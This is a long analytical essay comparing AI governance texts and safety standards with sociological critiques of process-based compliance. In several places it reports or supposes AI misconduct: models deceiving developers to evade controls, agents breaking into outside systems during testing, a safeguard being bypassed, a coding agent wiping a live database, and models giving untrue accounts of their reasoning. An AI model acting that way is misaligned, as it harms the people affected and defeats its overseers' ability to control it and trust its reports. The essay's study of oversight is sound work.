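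When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

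Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the EU's. It covers deaths and injuries that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an agent broke into an outside company's systems during a test without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident might not count.

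SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for the employees SB 53 protects, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The European draft let providers decide whether to have such a channel.

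The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress or a court could displace one.

### The White House accord

At federal level, the main text for frontier developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls and audits:

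1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
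4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The layers resemble the four responsibilities in the EU code, but the accord is far less detailed. It contains no rules on the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results, according to the National Law Review. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

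The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that came out of the meeting:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for bringing in technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
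| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. Stan reports that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the board committee may meet on or before the day the standards are due with no audit to discuss. The standards are also internal, so each company could write different ones.

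The December wording also makes the auditor's role unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is a check on the process. In the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), both the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety", which sounds closer to testing the product. An auditor could do either or both, but would need to see records and talk to staff to judge the controls, and to run the model to judge the model itself.

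Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the Federal Trade Commission might enforce it by acting against a company that breaks a public promise. But Cato also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", the word the accord uses. The more specific deadlines, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, are easier to check.

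### Practices for incidents in training and testing

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and evaluate models. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices address AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls.

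The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A developer would watch for unexpected activity, shut down the unwanted behaviour, confirm that it had contained the problem before letting agents resume work, and notify the government. The agencies adapted many of the practices from established guidance on cybersecurity incidents. The practices apply to the stage of development at which the 2026 break-ins occurred. All of them are voluntary, including notifying the government.

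### Culture and enforcement

Only the EU code makes promoting a safety culture a commitment in its own right. ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft of EN 18286 each mention culture in a note on how top management can show commitment.

| Text | Does it name culture? | Procedures it relies on | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In a note only | Risk assessment, chosen controls, internal audit | Nobody directly; a certifier can withdraw a certificate, and a customer can require one by contract |
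| EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) | In a note only | Quality management, testing, monitoring after release | Nobody directly; authorities can enforce Article 17 from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in Measure 8.3 | Safety framework, model reports, divided responsibilities | Nobody directly; the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties behind it |
| SB 53 | No | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower channel | California's Attorney General |
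| White House accord | No | Controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No designated agency; possibly the Federal Trade Commission |
| October 2026 incident practices | No | Preparation, detection, response, recovery, reporting | Nobody |

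## The case for product standards

A company can keep every record that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, hold its management reviews on schedule, and still sell a system that hurts people, such as a diagnostic tool that misses tumours. Supporters of product standards conclude that someone should test the system.

Someone who distrusts the manufacturer can also repeat a product test. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes an EU specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV and SARS-CoV-2. It fixes the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople administer the test, which results to record and which thresholds the product must exceed. A laboratory could buy a kit, run the experiments and fail the product without speaking to the manufacturer. An inspector of a management system depends much more on the company's records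 and staff. Someone testing an unreleased AI model needs the developer to provide access, but can then choose questions the developer hasn't seen.

Clear thresholds are also cheaper to follow. Pouget and Zuhdi argue that unclear rules in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, created costs that fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized companies. They worry that the AI Act will do the same. A start-up can compare its system with a numerical threshold, but it may need a lawyer to work out whether people can oversee the system "effectively", as the Act requires.

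### The dispute in software engineering

Makers of safety-critical software have often had to show regulators that they followed a prescribed development process. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report, argued that this is weak evidence of safety. A team can complete every prescribed review and still ship a dangerous fault, for example because it misunderstood what the software had to do. The report recommended that developers make explicit claims about how their system would behave, and in what conditions, and support them with direct evidence from testing and analysis. It called this a dependability case, which is close to what AI companies now call a safety case.

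IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, takes the disputed process-based approach. It assigns a system one of four safety integrity levels according to the risk from a failure, and lists measures for each level. For software, these are mostly techniques for designing, coding and testing. Critics object that using the techniques doesn't show that the program fails as rarely as its level requires.

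Defenders of process evidence reply that tests alone can't show this either. Suppose a flight-control program must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic as for the coding agent, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine, to be 95% confident that the program meets this limit. Confidence in such a program has to come partly from how people designed and checked it. Process also protects the test evidence, since without records of versions and changes nobody can be sure that the company shipped the program it tested. The committee accepted this last point, and wanted a rigorous process to support direct evidence but not to replace it.

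AI makes things harder for both sides. Engineers can break conventional software into simple parts, check each one and then check the combination, which gives them direct evidence beyond what they get from testing the whole. Pouget and Zuhdi compare most machine-learning systems to a human body instead of an engine, because nobody designed the internal parts by hand. That leaves intensive testing as the main source of direct evidence. For this reason, the software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. Pouget and Zuhdi think the same difficulty explains why many AI standards focus on governance, transparency and human control, and are vague about technical requirements.

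### Explainability

Explainability, robustness and fail-safe design are the usual examples of what a product standard for AI could specify. Standards bodies have published documents on all three, though some contain more procedure than a reader would expect from their titles.

IEEE 7001 covers transparency in autonomous systems, from robots to chatbots. IEEE (2021) describes the standard's levels of transparency as "measurable" and "testable". Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped to write a late draft, which they explain in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access.

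The draft has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and can go up to 5. A tester only has to decide whether the feature at a given level is present. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
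|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
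| 4 | A "what would you do if ... ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

If a coding agent wiped a customer's database, a log at level 2 would let an investigator find the command that did it. A log at level 4 should also contain the agent's reason for running it.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a company could comply by supplying only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and want companies to state the level for each group. They leave the choice of level to an ethical risk assessment. Pouget and Zuhdi criticise the standard for not linking its levels to risk, which leaves companies with little guidance on how much transparency is enough.

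Finding a feature is also easier than judging whether it works. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. Such an account would not meet the draft's honesty requirement, but a tester who only checked for a "why" function would pass the model.

Winfield and colleagues call the draft "a process standard" because it doesn't prescribe how designers should build each feature, but that freedom is normal in a product standard as Cihon draws the distinction. The scale for lawyers, however, does concern process. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the manufacturer can reach all four levels without changing the robot. It reaches level 1 through certification to ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, level 2 with an ethical risk assessment, level 3 with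 processes for ethical governance, and level 4 with complete audit trails for all of these.

The newer document on explainability, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes methods for explaining models and when each is suitable. It is a technical specification, which Pouget and Zuhdi describe as a precursor to a full standard, for use when much is still uncertain. Because it is a guide to help developers choose a method, a tester couldn't use it to fail a system.

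### Robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks to changes in their inputs. Its second part, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), deals with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a property holds. A proof is attractive because no one can test every input. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has more than 10<sup>7,000</sup> possible versions.

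In one example in the document, a network correctly labels a photograph as a car. The developer wants a proof that the label stays the same if someone rotates the photograph by any angle within 5 degrees.

A much smaller, invented classifier is enough to show how such a proof works. It looks at only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, and calculates:

score = 2*a* − *b* − 0.3

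A positive score means "car" and a negative one means "airplane". An image with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 scores 0.5, so the answer is "car".

Suppose the answer must not change when each pixel becomes up to 0.1 brighter or darker. In the worst case, *a* falls to 0.5 and *b* rises to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.2. The score is still positive, so the classifier labels every image in the range "car", including those nobody tried. If the permitted change is 0.2, the worst case is *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, which gives a score of −0.1 and provides the tester with a counterexample. A change of up to *e* in each pixel can lower the score by at most 3*e*, so the answer stays the same as long as *e* is below about 0.167.

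In a large network, finding the exact worst case may take too long. The tester can instead calculate a wider range that is certain to contain every possible score. With changes of up to 0.1, the toy classifier's scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, but a rough method might only narrow them to between −0.1 and 1.1. Since that range includes negative numbers, the result is inconclusive, even though the classifier is stable. ISO/IEC allows for a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

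A proof of this kind covers only variations of one image, so a photograph of a different car needs its own proof. Developers can sometimes prove a property for all valid inputs, but they first have to define which inputs are valid. This is easier for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs have clear meanings, than for a system whose inputs are pixels.

The document requires a developer who uses a stability criterion, for example, to define the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property to prove. But the 5 degrees is only an illustration, and a developer who chose 1 degree could satisfy the same clause. In effect, the document specifies how to carry out a test and lets the developer choose the pass mark. That makes it closer to a process standard than a product standard, although a regulator could turn it into a product standard by setting the pass mark.

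The third part of the series, on statistical methods, has the same gap. This draft, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), requires developers to specify the disturbances a system should withstand, set thresholds and justify them in writing. They must then test the system against each disturbance separately where possible, and against meaningful combinations. They must keep checking after release, at intervals that depend on the risk.

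One of the draft's examples is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise is a disturbance within its intended use, while Austrian German is outside it. A company that accepts a 2-point drop in accuracy from background noise and another that accepts a 10-point drop could both conform if they justified their thresholds and met them.

### Fail-safe design

A system fails safely if a fault leaves it in a harmless state, as when a train's brakes come on after the air pressure drops. IEEE 7009, published in July 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Wallace, the chair of its working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. According to IEEE (2024), it sets out specific methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms.

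The original plan was closer to a pure product standard. The project description on StandICT.eu included procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's summary of the finished standard doesn't mention this scale. The working group has since begun an extension, for which Wallace lists search terms such as "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "safety management system". These terms mostly concern how an organisation learns from failures, so the extension will probably involve more process.

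ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification that covers a related property, whether a person or an outside system can intervene. According to its introduction, it is primarily guidance, though one clause contains requirements. Under the specification, a controllable system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

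A coding agent whose stop button only closes the window fails both conditions, because the agent appears to have stopped but is still running. If the agent can no longer receive or execute any feasible instructions, the specification classifies it as out of control. The specification also counts uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator who can't tell what the agent is doing shouldn't assume it is safe. However, the introduction suggests only a "reasonable" time for handing over control. A product standard would have to add details such as the two-second limit in the coding-agent example.

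| Document | Requirements or guidance | What it mainly specifies |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Requirements | Features that a tester can find, plus some company procedures |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Guidance | Methods for explaining models |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Requirements and recommendations | How to prove robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Requirements and recommendations | How to test robustness statistically |
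| IEEE 7009 | Requirements | Methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Mostly guidance | Conditions and design methods for outside control |

### The EU's product-safety model

The EU designed its product-safety law for ordinary goods. A law states essential requirements in broad terms, and standards supply the detail. The manufacturer considers the product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, then reduces the risks in a set order: safe design, protective measures, and information for the user. For example, the maker of a surgical instrument rounds its edges before adding a warning label. The European standards bodies want the resulting requirements to be "objectively verifiable", and the specification for HIV tests shows how precise they can be.

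Narrow AI has fitted into this system fairly well. Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI-based medical devices CE-marked between 2015 and March 2020, more than half of them for radiology, even though no standard covered AI in that setting. Regulators were comfortable because each device had a narrow purpose and its developers had trained it on a well-defined dataset.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and using it to give medical advice requires different tests from using it to run job interviews. Functional-safety standards also assume that a manufacturer controls the data, design and evaluation of its product. A company that builds on someone else's model controls only some of these.

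Reed and colleagues describe knowledge as scattered along this supply chain. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it, while the user knows the use but may not know the limitations. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 can provide for what is effectively a driving test because a self-driving car has a known purpose. An AI agent chooses its own means to a goal, so a tester can't list in advance everything it might do. But Reed and colleagues see the same problem in internal governance, which also relies on people foreseeing the risks, so their argument weakens the case for process standards too.

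Someone must also choose the pass mark, and for some harms this is a political decision. CEN and CENELEC have been reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because they believe they lack the expertise and authority. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the European Commission set them. The Commission might, for instance, require further investigation of a job-evaluation system whose scores consistently differ by 20% between protected groups, and set a much lower threshold for a system that controls access to medical care.

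Laboratories also need to get similar results from the same test, which is difficult when a model can answer the same question differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories compare measured properties, such as an error rate, instead of exact outputs. Each laboratory would fix the software version and random settings for a baseline, vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results changed. This would make tests more repeatable, but it would not settle the dispute over whether they measure the dangers that matter.

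The existing standards bodies may be the wrong organizations to write such tests. Roberts and Ziosi's main evidence in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* is 50 interviews with standards experts about fairness in language models. They conclude that the formal bodies should handle well-established issues and leave detailed technical specifications for advanced AI to newer, faster institutions working in partnership with them. Their case study covers only one kind of harm, but safety tests would also suffer from how slowly ISO and IEC standards are revised.

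### Tests before release

In 2026 the heads of two frontier developers proposed new institutions that could keep dangerous models off the market. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol. According to TechCentral, Anthropic also showed that less capable rival models could do the same things. A published test could have let both sides check this before the launch.

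Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in July. He wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that polices Wall Street with industry money and under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and risks from autonomous action.

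At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The requirement would cover open and closed models from any country, with exemptions for start-ups and academic systems. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point.

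Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei's agency could block releases from the start, while Hassabis's body would depend on companies' cooperation until its tests became compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks this difference matters a great deal. He says that a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion" and notes that comparable international bodies in banking and finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

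Industry funding could also give companies influence over the tests, which is presumably why Hassabis wants independent experts to be in the majority. The body would also answer to the federal government, and the administration would keep the export-control powers it used in June, so passing the tests wouldn't guarantee that a model stayed on the market.

A review in the 30 days before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing.

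Hassabis hasn't explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The timing of a test matters most for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). No authority can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so a regulator that finds a dangerous ability a week after release has few options.

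## The case that process standards mostly produce paperwork

Sociologists have a theory of why an organisation might keep perfect safety records without becoming safer. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why modern organisations kept adding departments, policies and procedures if these didn't control the work. Researchers who watched people at work often saw them break the rules and ignore the plans.

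Their answer was legitimacy. The public, courts and governments expect a responsible organisation to have certain things, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organisation that has them gains trust and money whether or not they improve its work. Following accepted procedures also helps it avoid claims of negligence.

Accepted procedures are general, so following them to the letter can get in the way of particular work. Organisations cope by separating their formal procedures from the work they actually do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and managers avoid data on results. In their example, a hospital undertakes to treat patients, not to cure them, and tries to ignore its cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often take credentials at face value because that is more comfortable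 than inspecting.

Meyer and Rowan expected less ceremonial compliance where outsiders can judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they struggle to appraise the output of a school or a research and development unit. Outsiders can judge some of a frontier developer's output but not all of it. Customers soon notice whether a coding agent writes good code, but few could tell that it deletes the wrong files once in 1,000 tasks. On this theory, a developer would control its models' abilities closely and their safety more ceremonially. This is only a prediction, since the 1977 paper is theoretical and ends with hypotheses for others to test.

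### Policy without practice, and practice without result

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. They argue that growing pressure on organisations to do what their policies say has made means–ends decoupling more common and more important.

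The coding-agent company could fail in either way. If its risk officer signs the assessment without reading it, the company has a policy but doesn't practice it. Or she could read every page, question the team and order 3,000 more test tasks, none of which involves a live customer database. The agent could then pass and, a month later, wipe a customer's live database. An inspector looking for faked records would find none, because the officer had done everything recorded.

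Bromley and Powell say this second failure makes internal structures more complex, leads to constant reform, and diverts resources from the organisation's main goals. After the database incident, the company might add a second form and a committee to review both forms. Engineers would then spend time on the forms that they could have spent building a better sandbox.

A company's practices can diverge from its policies without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that policy and practice diverged in different ways and for different reasons, even among companies under identical pressure. Where local units responded without coordinating across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

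### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines "safety work" as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and safety meetings. The "safety of work" is the actual prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is very hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. An organisation that stopped performing it couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and they wouldn't let it keep operating.

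*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to workplace inspectors, explains that a written safety procedure prevents an accident only if someone reads it, remembers it and acts differently as a result. Provan had come across a 26-page procedure for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Inspectors end up checking documents like this because they can't watch every site and because crews behave differently when an inspector arrives.

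The risk assessment for the coding agent depends on a similar chain. The officer has to learn that customers will run the agent unattended, the team has to accept her concern, someone has to write new tests, the tests have to expose the fault, and the fix has to work. If each of these five steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time, compared with about 77% if each step succeeds 95% of the time. A diligent company can therefore get much more from the same procedure than a slightly careless one, even if their paperwork looks identical.

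*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks, and that line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but that there is very little specific evidence of when it does. Provan added that there is no fixed standard for safety, only a point at which the people concerned agree that something is acceptable. If he is right, a product standard needs the same agreement before anyone can set its pass mark.

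### The normalization of deviance

An organisation can also become less safe while its staff follow the rules and take them seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. She told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules* that the apparent violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules", although she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a launch schedule.

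The problem was the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets that hot gas had damaged on earlier flights. Each time, engineers reported the damage, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. They also made repairs, such as adding a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the problem as acceptable because the shuttle kept returning. In each review, engineers used the previous decision as the baseline, so they came to accept more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

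Suppose the coding-agent company replaces its limit of 1 harmful command in 1,000 tasks with a rule that each version be about as safe as the last, allowing a failure rate up to 20% higher. If the first version is exactly at the old limit and every update uses the full allowance, the tenth update fails in about 6 tasks out of 1,000. The risk officer could have read every assessment and truthfully reported a small change each time. The old limit would have ruled out even the first update. Testers might have missed such a small increase, but they would have caught later violations, provided the company couldn't change the limit.

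### Three accidents and what they show about AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift, through four mechanisms taken from earlier research. Production pressure moves the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution. Past success gives false assurance. Dividing work among many teams creates "structural secrecy", in which information doesn't reach the people who could act on it, even if no one is deliberately hiding it. Oversight loses its independence as regulators and industry grow closer. If they are right, a developer could complete every safety process it has and still drift towards a disaster, because the drift happens through those processes.

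Barkett and colleagues take their evidence from three accidents. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the O-rings fail, and managers overruled them. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof has shifted in the same way at AI companies, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier and are about racing in general, not how today's companies decide on releases. OpenAI chose caution in at least one case, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But its new procedures after the Hugging Face incident don't show that it has avoided NASA's pattern, since NASA also made repairs after each warning.

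The second accident is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Staff had grown used to handling small faults informally, so warnings never reached people who could have acted on them. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 resemble this in one way, since the test's design no longer matched the actual system. But Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that most accounts of Three Mile Island blame the plant's complexity and how quickly one fault led to another. If those accounts are right, a better culture might not have prevented the accident.

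The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled some of its own engineers. AI companies that write, run and judge their own safety tests are in a similar position, but aviation had an established regulator whose independence could erode, while oversight of frontier AI is still new.

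The 737 MAX is also an awkward example to use against process standards in particular, because the regulator was certifying a product. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited the system's successful use in a military tanker, although it worked differently in the airliner. This was a failure of product evidence, much like relying on a coding agent's test results when the tests included no live databases.

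Barkett and colleagues chose accidents with unusually full records. Their comparison omits organisations that faced the same pressures and avoided an accident, so it shows how drift can lead to disaster but not how often it does. The paper says that it "cannot offer a smoking gun", and that AI companies are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were. AI failures are also harder to inspect than a burnt O-ring, which makes the comparison less exact but also makes drift harder to notice.

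Kroll and colleagues draw on the same three accidents and describe much AI auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They also warn against treating culture as something a company can install. In the experiments they cite, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. A risk officer's signature may also have little effect if her colleagues see it as a formality. But Kroll and colleagues are just as critical of treating benchmark scores as proof of safety, so their argument doesn't favour product tests either.

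### Appearing safe while racing

Several critics think competition between AI companies makes decoupling almost inevitable. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left in February and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Two resignations are limited evidence, since satisfied employees rarely make public statements, and neither researcher's remark identifies a skipped safety procedure. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat from earlier promises, including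 by companies that had once broadly prohibited military work.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

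As sceptics point out, the charge and Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could both be accurate, because the standard doesn't prohibit racing. A customer who sees the certificate might think the certifier had assessed whether Anthropic was racing, when it hadn't. However, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may agree on little beyond the charge.

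In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) worried about "safety washing", in which audits make a company look safe without making it safe. They argued that fixed audit standards can do harm because they become outdated within a year or so as AI changes. They still wanted auditors to examine the development process, partly because tampering with the training data can be invisible in the finished model. They proposed a permanent board to keep the audit methods up to date.

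### What critics want instead

Critics of voluntary rules generally want requirements that a company can't waive when a rival pulls ahead. Barkett and colleagues recommend outside evaluators who don't need a developer's cooperation or money and who publish their findings, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after air crashes. They also recommend that a release advance only on positive evidence of safety. Much of what they recommend is still process, such as requiring companies to answer safety objections in writing and escalate them outside the chain of managers who want to ship. They mainly object to companies judging their own processes.

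Licensing would require a company to get permission before it trained or released a powerful model. Dario Amodei's proposed federal agency would have a similar effect. But a licensing body can also accept paperwork at face value. To avoid this, it would have to examine the model itself or watch the company's work.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Under strict liability, the coding-agent company would owe the customer for the wiped database no matter who had signed the assessment. Under a negligence rule, the signed assessment might help the company's defence even if nobody had read it. Neither rule deters much if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

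Some critics want to halt the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, called for prohibiting it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A halt would avoid the question of whether a company's process works, but someone would still have to verify that every company and country had stopped.

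### What a written promise can do

Defenders of process standards reply that even a written promise nobody intended to keep can be useful. Staff can cite it in an argument with managers, as Cihon expected, and a regulator or court can compare it with what the company did, as under California's SB 53. In the November statement, the organisers could cite a commitment because Anthropic had made it in writing, but Anthropic had still dropped it.

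Meyer and Rowan were less dismissive than the word "ceremony" suggests. They wrote that people who publicly commit to a formal structure also commit to making things work behind the scenes, and that this good faith is "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall.

Ceremonial adoption can also become real. Later researchers have described organisations that adopted a policy for show and then put much more effort into carrying it out, often as outside monitoring grew. A company might hire a risk officer to satisfy a customer and find that she takes the job seriously, recruits others who do, and makes it embarrassing to launch without her. This reply is strongest where the gap between policy and practice came from confusion, as in some of the companies that Crilly and colleagues studied. But it only covers policy–practice decoupling,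 and a policy that a company follows in full can still fail to prevent accidents.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on how companies revise their safety frameworks. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. Researchers could code each revision and place it on a timeline with incidents and rival launches. However, a rival's launch can also bring new safety information, such as evidence that a dangerous ability is closer than expected, so the same revision could fit both accounts.

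The most useful evidence about policy–practice decoupling would be decisions that a process changed, such as a delayed release, an added test, or a manager overruled because of an objection. If 50 reviews in a row changed nothing, the reviews might be a formality, or the teams might have fixed the problems beforehand because they knew a review was coming. Earlier drafts and interviews with staff could help show which.

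Detecting means–ends decoupling requires evidence about harm. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that research on corporate social responsibility should examine what effect companies' programmes have, not only whether companies carry them out. For AI, that would mean comparing a company's incidents before and after it adopts a process, and comparing them with incidents at similar companies that didn't adopt it. There are few frontier developers and, so far, few serious incidents, so only a large difference would be detectable.

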